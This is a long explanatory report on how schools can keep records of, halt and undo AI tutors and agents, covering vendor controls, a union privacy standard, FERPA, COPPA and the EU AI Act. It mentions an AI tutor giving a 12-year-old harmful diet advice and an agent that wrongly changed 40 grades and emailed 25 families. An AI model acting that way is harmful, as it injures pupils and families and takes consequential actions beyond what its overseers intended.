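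In a test on 50 database tasks, taking snapshots and rolling back added 3 per cent to the total time. Task quality improved fifteenfold in a Mario game in which the agent could return to an earlier point after losing, and scores rose 1.4-fold in the other two games. Guo and colleagues measured how fast the system worked and how well agents played with it, but not how often a rollback restored everything it should have.

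The system also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on, which is false every day in a school where 60 teachers use the same gradebook. The prototype handles only database changes, so somebody would still have to write the compensating action for an email.

Measured recovery rates are scarce elsewhere too. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, observes that research on agent memory has not adopted database engineers' standard measures for recovery, including how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much data it loses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) names rollback as the part of its design furthest from what current production systems can do. If a vendor promises a school "undo", the school could ask for a demonstration on a test class in which the agent changes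 40 grades and a teacher then adds a few more. After the agent's changes were undone, the school would check whether every grade was correct.

After a rollback, an agent can have outdated information about the current state of the system. Its conversation may still include a statement that it lowered 40 grades, although the grades are back to normal. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such statements become outdated once somebody restores an earlier state. Deleting the conversation would remove them, but it would also remove the information that the agent's last attempt failed. Guo and colleagues keep the conversation and add a notice that a rollback has taken place. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the conversation and the files to the earlier point, and gives the agent separate notes on what went wrong.

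### Deciding before the action

Nobody can unsend an email, so it is best to catch a wrong one before it goes out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding an agent's outside actions in a queue for checking. If the 25 emails had waited in such a queue until the head of science looked at them on Monday, no family would have received one.

Holding every action would make the agent useless for routine work, so the school has to choose which ones to hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes classifying actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. In the gradebook, changing a grade would be reversible as long as the software saves the old value. Emailing a family would be irreversible, so it would need authorisation.

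The person authorising an action should be able to see how it would be undone. *POLAR* (2026) notes that with earlier systems, people could inspect the rollback only after it had run. POLAR works out the recovery steps beforehand and shows them with the request. A teacher would see that the software can restore the 40 grades but cannot recall the 25 emails, and could approve the grades while holding the emails back.

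## What do vendors now provide and promise?

Most schools have to rely on the controls in commercial products and any rights they can add to the contract, because few can use the recovery systems that researchers have built for agents. The large AI companies now let institutions export conversations and turn off functions for chosen groups, but they offer much less to schools that want to rerun an old conversation or continue using last year's model.

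The table compares ChatGPT and Claude with the commitments Microsoft made in September 2026, when it signed a contract standard for American schools.

| Control | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu (December 2026 unless dated) | Claude Enterprise, including Claude for Teachers for districts (December 2026) | Microsoft's education AI products under the standard (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content export | Messages, including PIN-locked chats | Chats, files, projects and some agent sessions with their tool calls | All data the vendor can reasonably export, in formats such as JSON or CSV |
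| Access and configuration logs | Audit, sign-in and app logs, kept for 30 days | Activity records, kept for six years; settings in force | Access logs, kept for at least 180 days; no required history of prompts or models |
| Retention of chats | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more (August 2025) | Set by the organisation, 30 days or more; users can delete sooner | Set by the institution |
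| Switches by function and age group | By function and user group | By feature, model, connector and role; no student accounts in Claude for Teachers | By product, grade, age and use |
| Version pinning | Older models for a transition period | Choice among available models | No term |
| Replay | Display of exported messages | Display of exported chats and sessions | No term |
| Plan required | Enterprise or Edu | Enterprise, free to verified US school districts | Any US district's Microsoft agreement, on request from 1 November 2026 |

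School products are often simpler to use. A teacher can open a Khanmigo transcript without export software, and MagicSchool alerts the teacher inside the product. But simple controls can also be limited. Khanmigo's off switch, for example, is only temporary. Google and Microsoft both let administrators turn off their chatbots, although Google does not yet separate its AI summaries from search.

### OpenAI's Compliance Platform

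Universities that use ChatGPT Edu and organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise can collect their records through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. It connects ChatGPT to the programs they use to find evidence for lawsuits, detect leaks of confidential data or watch for security problems.

To connect such a program, the university needs an Admin key, a credential that lets software request the records. OpenAI lets an owner or administrator of the university's workspace give a program access to audit, sign-in or app logs, but only an owner can give it access to conversation messages. A technician can therefore investigate suspicious sign-ins without access to what students wrote.

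The platform provides an append-only log of events and a way to query the current state. An investigator usually needs the log, because a query, like a settings page, doesn't show earlier states. The workspace's audit log records changes to the policies for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and authorised administrators can read that history in their console or through the platform.

The message logs include locked chats, which a user can open in ChatGPT only by entering a PIN. A student who locks a conversation about her health can keep it from a roommate who borrows her laptop, but not from university staff who have access to the platform. The university should tell students this before they rely on the lock.

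OpenAI keeps the platform's logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. In the school tutor case, the mother complained 35 days after the conversation. If a complaint at a university took as long, the platform's log of the conversation would have expired five days earlier. OpenAI saves chats indefinitely by default, according to its *Data governance and compliance* (2025), so the chat might still be in the student's account unless the student had deleted it.

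The download also has to keep working. If it fails on 1 March and nobody notices until 15 April, the university will permanently lose about the first two weeks of records. A change by OpenAI could cause such a failure. The company released a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and removed the old route on 5 June, so programs still using the old route stopped receiving conversations that day. OpenAI lists more than a dozen companies whose products connect to the platform, but names only one, Relativity, as supporting the new message logs. A university that uses another company's product may get a full record of sign-ins but no conversations. It could write its own connection or ask that company when it will support the new logs.

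Before an incident, the university should also check whether the exported events include the model version, the retrieved documents and any safety filter decisions. Without them, the export has the same gaps as any other transcript.

Some controls depend on the customer's edition or the user's role. OpenAI lets Enterprise owners stop people from switching between managed and personal accounts. Administrators of an Enterprise workspace do not automatically get the sensitive compliance permissions. OpenAI's index of help pages, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, also lists a network control that admits users only to approved workspaces, and describes it as a feature for Enterprise customers. The Edu edition may not have the same controls, so a university on that plan has reason to ask about each one by name.

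### Claude for schools

*Claude for Teachers*, Anthropic's product for American schools, offers accounts only to staff. A district therefore cannot use it to replace a pupil's tutor, though a teacher may still enter information about pupils into it.

The school's control depends on how the teacher signed up. A teacher who joins alone accepts the terms personally and becomes the controller of the data, and the account has no roles or permissions for the school to manage. Since 28 August 2026, a district has been able to set up its own organisation for free, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). Teachers who had already signed up with an email address on the district's domain then move into the managed account, where administrators decide which features, models and outside connections they can use.

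The district can export records through the Compliance API, which lets other software retrieve them. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the organisation's primary owner can turn it on. The district should know who that is before a complaint arrives. Once the API is on, the primary owner can use it to read or delete any teacher's chats, files and projects.

The export covers some of what a transcript leaves out. Anthropic's *Compliance API* lists the settings in force for each organisation, and its *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists tool calls as part of the content of agent sessions. A district that saved a copy of the settings every night would gradually build its own configuration log.

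However, users can delete the most important part. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, deleting a chat also deletes its messages and files, and the API then lists only an unnamed chat with a deletion date. Suppose a teacher used Claude to draft an email that wrongly accused a pupil of cheating, then deleted the chat. The district could establish when the chat was deleted, but not whether the accusation came from Claude or the teacher.

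Even if nobody deletes anything, activity records and chats can expire years apart. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a retention period of six years for activity records, while the organisation chooses the period for chats. That period can be as short as 30 days, and Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* warns that nobody can recover expired data. The chosen period does not apply to some features, including coding sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud.

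An owner can download audit logs of events from the past 180 days. Anthropic leaves chat titles and content out of this download, so the district needs a separate export to match an event with what somebody wrote.

Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), new terms that reduce the service's overall security or functionality do not apply to public schools until renewal unless both sides agree in writing. This protects schools against changes to the terms, but the addendum does not promise to keep a particular model. Anthropic also gives notice before adding a subprocessor, with 15 days to object, and lets districts audit its controls once a year.

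### The teachers' unions' standard

On 7 September 2026, Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI, signed the academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement with ten principles and several technical addenda. Anthropic joined on 10 November (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). The academy came out of a five-year, $23 million partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*), so it is responsible for enforcing the agreement against its own partners.

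Much of the agreement concerns privacy. It bans training AI models on student or teacher data, with a narrow exception for safety and security. Several other terms affect whether a school can reconstruct an incident or stop a function.

The institution sets the retention period for prompts and outputs and can start a deletion itself. The vendor then has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. The vendor may keep data longer if the law requires it or if the data is needed for an investigation or a safety purpose.

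The vendor must log all access to the data, keep those logs for at least 180 days and prevent ordinary users from changing them. The logs would help answer the mother's question about whether anyone at the school saw the advice, but a chat may be deleted before its access log. If the tutor's vendor had signed the standard and the district kept chats for 30 days, the chat of 5 October could have been gone by the time she complained on 9 November. The log would still show that the teacher opened it on 6 October, but nobody could read what the teacher saw. In a district that keeps chats for a year, the advice would still be available if a parent complained after eight months, but the vendor might already have deleted the record of who opened it.

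The rules on agents are stricter. A school must be able to turn off every agent function for students. Functions that take consequential actions outside the vendor's own systems must stay off until an administrator enables them. The agreement also calls for explicit approval, limited permissions, human oversight and complete logs.

The phrase about the vendor's own systems could be disputed. If a student's agent emails a teacher and Microsoft runs both mailboxes, the email might never leave Microsoft's systems, so the vendor could argue that the function need not be off by default. The requirement for explicit approval may still cover it. A district could avoid the dispute by naming the actions it wants off, such as sending messages and submitting work.

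The term headed "No Feature Creep" still lets vendors add features. To activate a function that collects new data, acts in new ways or materially changes how the AI operates, a vendor must give notice and let administrators manage the setting, but the function can be on by default. Google gave notice of its August launch of Gemini in Classroom and provided an off switch, so this term might not have prevented it.

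The term also sets no notice period. It refers to the customer's own licence and data agreements, although the academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices". A district that wants 30 days' notice should write that into its contract. It could also ask the vendor to confirm that replacing the model counts as a material change, which would give the district a warning but no right to keep the old model.

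Users must be able to see and erase what the product remembers about them, and to turn its memory off. Young users do this through their school. The 12-year-old's mother could have found the note about an 18-year-old wrestler and had it removed. Erasure is permanent, so the school should export the note first if it is still investigating.

### When the vendor stores nothing

Under zero data retention, the vendor does not keep prompts or outputs after the session ends. This protects students if somebody later breaks into the vendor's systems, but it means the vendor has no conversation to hand over after a complaint.

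The standard requires the academy to acknowledge on a form that it alone is responsible for keeping records of its conversations. The form includes a box to confirm that the academy has its own secure logging system. The form binds only the academy, but any school that chose zero retention would face the same problem. A university that built its own assistant could save each message before sending it to the model. But a school that uses a finished chatbot would usually be responsible for records it could not make, because the messages pass only through the vendor's software.

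The academy also intends to delete its own session data at the end of each session unless it has chosen to keep it longer for a specific educational purpose. Investigating complaints may not count as an educational purpose, so a district that copied this wording might have no transcripts to review when someone complains.

Zero retention can also limit which models a customer can use. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says some models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, require 30 days' retention unless Anthropic has authorised an exception. A school vendor that builds on Anthropic's API might therefore have to choose between using a newer model and promising that nobody stores the children's messages.

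### Which terms can a district enforce?

Microsoft has signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, and its fact sheet of the same title offers the agreement's protections to every American school district from 1 November 2026. A district has to ask for the protections, but it can add them to an existing contract without renegotiating it. Microsoft's Justin Spelhaug told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early December.

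Anthropic's arrangement may be broader. Modan reports that the terms apply to the company's existing agreements with districts, and AFT (2026) describes them as enforceable in thousands of schools. A district should still get written confirmation, because a signed addendum will be more useful in a dispute than a general announcement.

Once the protections are in its agreement, a district can enforce the terms on training, retention, export, student agents and new features, as well as the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. Fortune (2026) reported that districts can cancel the contract and seek damages if a company breaks the rules. But the right to cancel applies to a material breach that the vendor has failed to fix, and the standard sets no amount for damages, leaving the district with the remedies in its own contract and the law. If that contract limits what the vendor can owe,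 the district should ask whether the limit still applies.

Only the academy can enforce some of the vendor's other promises. The vendor must publish plain-language guides to its products for families, but the standard gives families and districts no right to sue if the vendor fails to do so. The same applies to the independent study of how well the products work for different groups of students. The addendum, which contains the approved uses, the retention choice and the zero-retention form, covers only the academy's own dealings with the vendor.

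The logging rules are less clear. They are in a technical addendum that sets minimum requirements for vendors, but only "the Academy" has the right to query the logs. In the introduction that term means the National Academy, while in the definitions it means "the signing institution", which might include a district that signed its own copy. A district can avoid a dispute over the meaning by writing its own name and the 180-day minimum into the clause.

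The academy can withdraw a vendor's right to claim that it meets the standard, but it must first allow reasonable time for repairs and consult senior staff if the two sides disagree. It cannot withdraw the right merely because a repair is unfinished if the vendor is working on it diligently. The academy, the AFT or a district can still ask a court to act at once against serious continuing harm. If the academy expels a vendor, districts keep the protections they have already added to their contracts.

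### Products and controls that the standard omits

The standard covers generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It expressly excludes general-purpose search, productivity and workplace-assistance products, even when schools use them, so the agreement would not give districts a right to use Google Search without AI Overview even if Google signed it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works in programs such as Word and Outlook, may fall under the same exclusion. A district could reasonably think that Microsoft's signature covers the assistant its teachers use every day, so it should ask Microsoft for a written list of covered products before relying on the standard. The National Academy for AI Instruction used the same definition in the copy that Anthropic signed.

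The definition also requires an agreement between the school and the AI provider. MagicSchool uses Anthropic's models, but a school's contract is with MagicSchool, so Anthropic's signature does not bind MagicSchool to the ten principles. The district would have to get that commitment from MagicSchool.

Even for products it covers, the agreement contains no term on replay, version pinning or rollback to an earlier model, and it does not require the vendor to keep a history of system prompts. A vendor could meet every term and still be unable to show a school what instructions its AI tutor had on 5 October.

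The vendor may also leave telemetry out of an export if it cannot reasonably link it to a user or account. Telemetry is technical data from which the vendor has removed identifying details, and the vendor may use it for debugging and product improvement. The export could therefore lack some of the details that would explain a fault, such as processing errors. Sparks also notes that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. Studies have found that AI models can often identify people by combining facts and writing styles from several anonymised sources, although none of these studies used student data.

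### Supporters and critics

Supporters value the standard mainly because schools can enforce it. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," said Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, likewise said the agreement had to "have teeth". The AFT presented it as a response to the lack of meaningful federal and state rules. Weingarten calls it a first step and wants the safeguards written into law. The children's advocacy group Fairplay also applauded the unions, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

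Spelhaug argues that companies have a special responsibility until lawmakers catch up. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to reassure schools, since New York and Los Angeles had restricted students' use of AI about a week before it announced the agreement. K-12 Dive reported in September that the unions hoped OpenAI and Anthropic would sign as well. As of 2 December, Keierleber had named only Anthropic as having joined Microsoft.

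Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did not adequately address AI's effects on students' well-being and learning. The standard does include some safety terms, such as a ban on chatbots designed to encourage emotional attachment. But a school could have full control over its data and still use an AI tutor that teaches badly. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York affiliate, helped announce the agreement but still supports the city's ban. He wants trained teachers to examine the products before anyone considers lifting the ban.

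Other critics doubt that the companies should handle so much school data. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado objected that Anthropic asked teachers to upload staff identity cards and encouraged them to add student rosters and attendance data. In August, Anthropic clarified that teachers might need their district's approval before uploading identifiable student work. The right to delete such data later helps little if a teacher should not have uploaded it.

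### Procurement checklists

A district can also ask for better controls before it signs a contract. California IT in Education (CITE) wrote the *AI Implementation Reference Guide for IT Teams*, a checklist, with technology staff from the state's county education offices. It covers some of the same topics as the standard: whether administrators can export logs, whether the district can set retention periods, and whether it can turn features off by role or restrict them by grade.

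CITE goes further than the standard does on agents, asking whether the district can review and reverse their actions. It also asks whether the vendor documents and dates significant updates, which would help a school find out what had changed before an incident. It recommends making a specific person or team responsible for AI oversight but doesn't require a committee.

A vendor can answer "yes" to many of the checklist's questions without offering much. A company that exports only the number of sign-ins per day could truthfully say yes to "Can administrators view or export usage logs?" CITE asks how long the vendor keeps logs but suggests no minimum. A district could ask CITE's question and require the standard's 180 days as the answer. It would still have to add its own questions about replay and version pinning, since CITE has none.

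Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* is much shorter, a "mini playbook" with five headings: data, training, security, access and transparency. It mentions retention, deletion, breach response and audit logs, but not rollback or switches for individual functions. It also includes a question about how the district will measure improvement after 90 days or a semester, which the other documents largely omit. A small district could get through the list in one meeting, but would need CITE's more detailed questions to learn whether it could turn off one part of the tutor.

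### Denver's choice of MagicSchool

Denver Public Schools had a longer selection process, a year that included a pilot of several products, a formal request for proposals, and comments from teachers, students and the community. In early 2026, the district narrowed teachers' access to ChatGPT over concerns about features and oversight. In the same period, it expanded its use of MagicSchool, training 1,200 teachers and making it the only AI tool approved for students districtwide.

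This account comes from Common Sense Privacy's *Why Denver Public Schools Restricted ChatGPT and Scaled Up MagicSchool*, published on 30 September 2026. Common Sense Privacy awards MagicSchool its privacy seal and presents the case as a success story for both. The account quotes three people from MagicSchool and one from the district. It is useful for learning what Denver decided, but it is weak evidence that MagicSchool was the better product.

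MagicSchool's staff attribute the choice to privacy and security, the fit with Denver's teaching and the people who support the product. Its chief executive, Adeel Khan, argues that schools using a general-purpose tool "end up managing the gaps themselves". Before users start typing, MagicSchool's tool for drafting special education plans, for example, shows a reminder to leave out names and identifying details. The reminder may prevent some mistakes, but a busy teacher can ignore it.

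Kali Peracchia, who leads AI instruction for the district, uses a chart of the two products' privacy ratings to explain the decision to families. The ratings use more than 200 criteria about how a company handles data, and MagicSchool's rose from 93 to 95 per cent between evaluations. A high score is relevant to whether a vendor will misuse a child's messages, but it doesn't show whether MagicSchool could reconstruct a bad answer or restore an earlier model. The account also doesn't specify which ChatGPT features worried the district, so another district cannot tell whether a different setting or edition would have solved the problem.

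## What must be kept, and what must be deleted?

The two main federal laws on American pupils' data don't set a specific number of days for keeping a chatbot transcript. If a vendor tells the school that privacy law required it to delete the girl's conversation, the school should ask which law, and how many days that law allows. Other laws require institutions to keep certain records for months or years, and a lawsuit can forbid deletion altogether. The school has to choose its own retention periods within those limits and make sure the vendor's contract matches them.

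### Is a chatbot transcript an education record?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools, districts and universities that receive money from the US Department of Education. It lets parents inspect their child's education records and restricts who else may see them. Students take over these rights at 18 or when they enter higher education.

The regulations on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page define an education record as one that is directly related to a student and maintained by the school or a party acting for it. The girl's conversation meets the first condition because it is stored under her name and concerns her diet. The moderation score for her message and the tutor's saved note about her probably meet it too. The system prompt probably does not, because it is the same for every pupil.

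Other data is harder to classify. Clarke (2026) notes that AI learning platforms record how long students hesitate before answering and how fast they move through the material. Langevine (2026), in *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, warns that data derived by AI may fall outside the definition.

The second condition depends on the meaning of "maintain", which the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted in *Owasso Independent School Dist. No. I-011 v. Falvo* (2002). Kristja Falvo, a mother in Oklahoma, objected to teachers who had pupils mark each other's work and call out the scores. The Court held that the scores were not education records at that stage. Justice Kennedy wrote that to maintain something is to preserve or retain it, and that the word suggests a filing cabinet in a records room or a "permanent secure database". The pupils handled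 the papers for only a few moments and were not acting for the school.

A tutor's transcript differs on both points. The vendor stores it for weeks or years on the school's behalf, under a contract. But some of Kennedy's reasoning supports the opposite answer. FERPA requires schools to log who has accessed a pupil's records and to give parents a hearing if they dispute the contents. Kennedy doubted that Congress meant to require such a hearing for every spelling test, and twenty messages about fractions look more like a spelling test than a registrar's file.

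The Court did not decide whether marks on individual assignments become education records once pupils hand the work in. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but rejected the suggestion that only centrally held files count as education records. He noted that FERPA has a separate exception for a teacher's private notes, which would be pointless if everything outside the central files were already exempt.

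*Owasso* does not settle whether stored chatbot transcripts are education records, but a school would be prudent to treat them as such. Wrongly excluding them could deny a parent a legal right, whereas wrongly including them would give some parents more access than the law requires.

The federal government is also reading the term broadly in a dispute about other records. The U.S. Department of Education has told school systems that parents must be able to review all of their child's education records. In November, it opened investigations into five districts over their handling of transgender students' gender identity. Gibbs (2026) reports in *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information* that the department argues schools cannot avoid FERPA by keeping such records in a separate file. By the same reasoning, a school could not avoid FERPA by leaving transcripts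 on a vendor's server.

On 2 December, the Justice Department said in a legal opinion that schools must give parents records about their child's gender identity on request (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*). The opinion is not binding, and the State of California (2026) disputes in a lawsuit that FERPA creates an affirmative duty to disclose. Students may type things to an AI tutor that they have not told their parents. A school that keeps transcripts should tell students beforehand that their parents may be able to read them.

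### What FERPA gives the girl's mother

If the transcript is an education record, the school has to let the mother inspect it within a reasonable time, and at most 45 days after her request. If her letter of 9 November counts as a request, the deadline is 24 December. The school also has to respond to reasonable requests for explanations of the record. It might have to explain what a moderation score of 0.48 means, for example, but this duty doesn't extend to finding out why the model gave its advice.

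The school may not destroy the record while her request is outstanding. FERPA sets no general minimum period for keeping records before a request, so it would not have stopped the school from deleting the conversation on 8 November. But if a deletion program ran on 10 November, the school could break the rule unintentionally. Whoever opens parents' letters therefore needs to know how to suspend deletion the same day.

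The mother can ask the school to correct the note that describes her daughter as an 18-year-old wrestler. If the school refuses, she can demand a hearing, and if she loses, she can add a statement that the school must keep with the disputed part of the record. FERPA gives her no right to erase a transcript that is accurate but embarrassing.

FERPA also requires a record of disclosures, which is much narrower than an access log. The school must note who asked for or received the girl's records and why, and keep that note as long as the records themselves. The requirement does not apply to school officials such as her teacher, so FERPA requires no entry for the teacher's visit on 6 October. To find out whether anyone at the school saw the advice, the school needs an access log that it has obtained by contract or set up itself. Such a log would also help the school meet its FERPA duty to use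 reasonable methods to ensure that staff open only the records they have a legitimate educational reason to see.

Parents cannot sue a school under FERPA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that enforcement falls mainly to the Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office. The Department can withhold federal money from a school that does not comply.

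### The vendor as a "school official"

A school normally needs a parent's written consent before it gives education records to an outsider. Most vendors rely on an exception that treats a contractor as a school official. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* explains that the contractor must perform a service for which the school would otherwise use employees, and that the school must have "direct control" over how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The regulations also require the contractor to follow FERPA's limits on passing the records on.

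In practice, the school exercises direct control through the contract. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* cites the Department's 2008 rulemaking, under which contracts must clearly limit vendors to appropriate educational uses of the data.

Schools can use this condition in negotiations. If a vendor cannot export the girl's conversation, pause its deletion or delete it when told to, the school has little control over how the vendor maintains it. The regulations do not list these functions, so a vendor that lacks one is not automatically in breach. But a vendor that wants to rely on the exception should be able to explain what the school controls instead.

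### Has the Education Department issued guidance on AI?

Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, explains that the Department's priority, completed in April, steers discretionary grant funding towards AI projects and is neither a regulation nor a mandate. The priority does not tell schools how long to keep transcripts.

The U.S. Department of Education's *SPPO Guidance List* (2025) features three privacy guides, none of them about AI. Two cover FERPA, one for parents and one for adult students, and the third covers a separate law on pupil surveys. Clarke describes the Department's attempts to update FERPA for AI platforms as modest, and in January Langevine asked the Department to issue binding guidance.

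According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), the Department planned to begin revising the FERPA regulations in September, including the definition of education records and the rules on disclosure to vendors. The law firm cautions that such dates are often aspirational and says the proposal might let parents sue. The Senate HELP Committee's *LIFE with AI Act* would expand the definition of education records by statute.

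*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the administration has withdrawn more than 100 of the Department's guidance documents, including one on AI bias. A district whose AI policy relies on federal guidance should check that the guidance is still in force.

### How long COPPA lets a vendor keep a child's messages

The girl is 12, so if the vendor is a commercial operator, COPPA makes it responsible for protecting her data. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

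Under the rule, an operator may now keep a child's data only while it reasonably needs them for the particular purposes behind the collection, and never indefinitely. The operator must publish a written retention policy in its online privacy notice that gives its purposes, its business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. A school can therefore look up the vendor's retention periods and compare them with the contract.

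Personal information includes anything about a child that the operator collects from the child online and combines with an identifier such as a name. This would cover what the girl typed under her account. To delete it, the operator must make sure nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business, so moving old chats to an archive that support staff can still search would not be enough.

Parents can at any time review the information an operator has collected from their child, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The right of review may let the mother see less than FERPA does, because the tutor's advice about breakfast is not information collected from her daughter.

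COPPA's right of deletion can also conflict with FERPA's ban on destroying requested records. Suppose the mother asks the school for the conversation on 9 November and tells the vendor to delete everything on 12 November. The school may not destroy the record while her request is open, but the COPPA rule lets her order the vendor to delete it. The rule's section on parents' rights makes no exception for an investigation. The school can avoid most of the difficulty by copying the record into its own files on the first day. If a lawsuit also requires the vendor to keep its copy, the lawyers will have to resolve the conflict.

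The operator of a voice product may collect a recording of a child's voice without a parent's consent to answer the child's request, but only if it collects no other personal information and deletes the recording immediately afterwards. An operator that relies on this exception therefore cannot play the recording back after a complaint.

In 2024, the Commission proposed an explicit exception that would let schools authorise the collection of pupils' data in place of parents. It left the exception out of the 2025 COPPA amendments because the Department of Education was planning to amend the FERPA regulations, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. The FERPA amendments were still only an item on the Department's agenda in July 2026. In the meantime, the Commission enforces COPPA under its existing guidance, which lets a school consent on parents' behalf when the vendor uses the data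 only for an educational purpose, so a vendor that depends on the school's consent is relying on guidance rather than the text of the rule.

In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of having set no limit until 2020 on how long it kept children's information. By then, Edmodo held data from about 36 million student accounts, of which only about one million were active. The Commission also said Edmodo had pushed its own COPPA duties onto schools and teachers. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the Commission suspended because the company could not pay.

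In the second case, against the school software company Illuminate Education in December 2025, the Commission relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A hacker had used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to access data on about 10 million students. The proposed order would require Illuminate to delete data it did not need and to publish a retention schedule. Neither case involved a company that kept transcripts for a few months to investigate complaints.

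### Does privacy law forbid useful logs?

The proposed COPPA amendments would have barred operators from keeping data for any "secondary purpose", which worried some companies and civil liberties groups. The American Civil Liberties Union was concerned that this could rule out uses that improve privacy and security. The Federal Trade Commission removed the phrase and explained that an operator may keep data for several purposes, as long as it discloses each one along with the business need and the time limit.

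Many commenters also wanted permission to keep children's data indefinitely for purposes such as security, preventing abuse, legal compliance and checking that a service is suitable for its users' ages. The Commission refused, but said that operators could set reasonable periods for any of these purposes. A vendor can therefore keep the girl's conversation for six months to investigate safety complaints if it has a real need to, publishes the purpose and the period, and then deletes the conversation. A vendor whose published policy mentions only "providing the tutoring service" has a much weaker case for keeping the conversation after the lesson ends, so the school should read the policy before signing.

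Privacy law stops the vendor from keeping every child's messages for ten years in case a new way of analysing them comes along. It also lets a parent order the deletion of a conversation that would have helped an investigator to explain somebody else's complaint. These limits do not affect the configuration log, because its system prompts, model versions and settings contain no pupil's data unless somebody has put it there.

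State law can be stricter. The Student Online Personal Protection Act in Illinois covers online products designed and marketed for schools. The school's written agreement must require the vendor to delete pupils' data, or transfer it to the school, once the data is no longer needed for the agreement's purposes. The agreement must also set a deadline for this.

Another Illinois law requires schools to keep a pupil's temporary record, which contains most of what is not in the permanent record, for at least five years after the pupil leaves. If the girl's conversation belonged in that record and she left school at 18, the school would have to keep it until she was 23. The school can comply with both laws by obtaining the conversation before the vendor deletes it. It first needs a policy on which conversations belong in the record, and should get legal advice on this. Adding only conversations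 that led staff to act would be far more manageable than adding every conversation.

### Duties to record and to stop

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), though other law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. A retention setting of 180 days would be slightly too short, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days.

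Many school chatbots fall outside these duties. In education, the high-risk uses are deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. This list would cover a tutor that marks pupils' work and uses the marks to steer what they learn next, but probably not one that only explains fractions. Even for a tutor that is covered, Article 12 does not expressly require logs to include the full text of conversations, so a provider might comply without being able to show what its tutor told a child.

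Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to believe that normal use of the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Neither article requires a separate switch for each function.

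These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already requires American hospitals to record activity in systems that contain electronic patient information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. Hospitals must also keep the required documentation for six years. Whether raw logs count as documentation is debatable, so a cautious hospital may keep them for six years too. The recording duty concerns activity, so a log may show that a nurse opened a patient's file through an AI assistant at 14:10 but not what the assistant answered.

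Public-records laws, which let people request government documents, give public bodies another reason to keep records. In 2025, the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State released thousands of pages of officials' ChatGPT conversations to a local reporter. State retention rules usually depend on what a record is about, not on the software that produced it. A principal's chat about next year's budget may have to be kept for years, while one about the wording of an invitation can be deleted almost at once. FERPA generally keeps identifiable pupil records out of public releases, so storing staff and student conversations separately makes requests easier to handle.

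### Legal holds

An American institution must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. If the mother's letter mentions a lawyer, the duty has probably begun. In federal court, a judge can impose remedies if a party lost irreplaceable electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The harshest remedies, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. An ordinary deletion program would not normally prove that, but one that kept running for months after a lawyer's letter would look suspicious.

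The hold should be specific. It might cover the girl's account from September to November, the access log for her records, and the tutor's configuration over the same months. Deletion can then continue for the other 9,999 pupils. The school must pass the hold on to the vendor, and the vendor must pass it on to any subprocessor that stores the messages, because notifying the school's own staff doesn't stop automatic deletion on another company's server. If the mother sues, FERPA lets the school give the court the records it needs for its defence without a subpoena.

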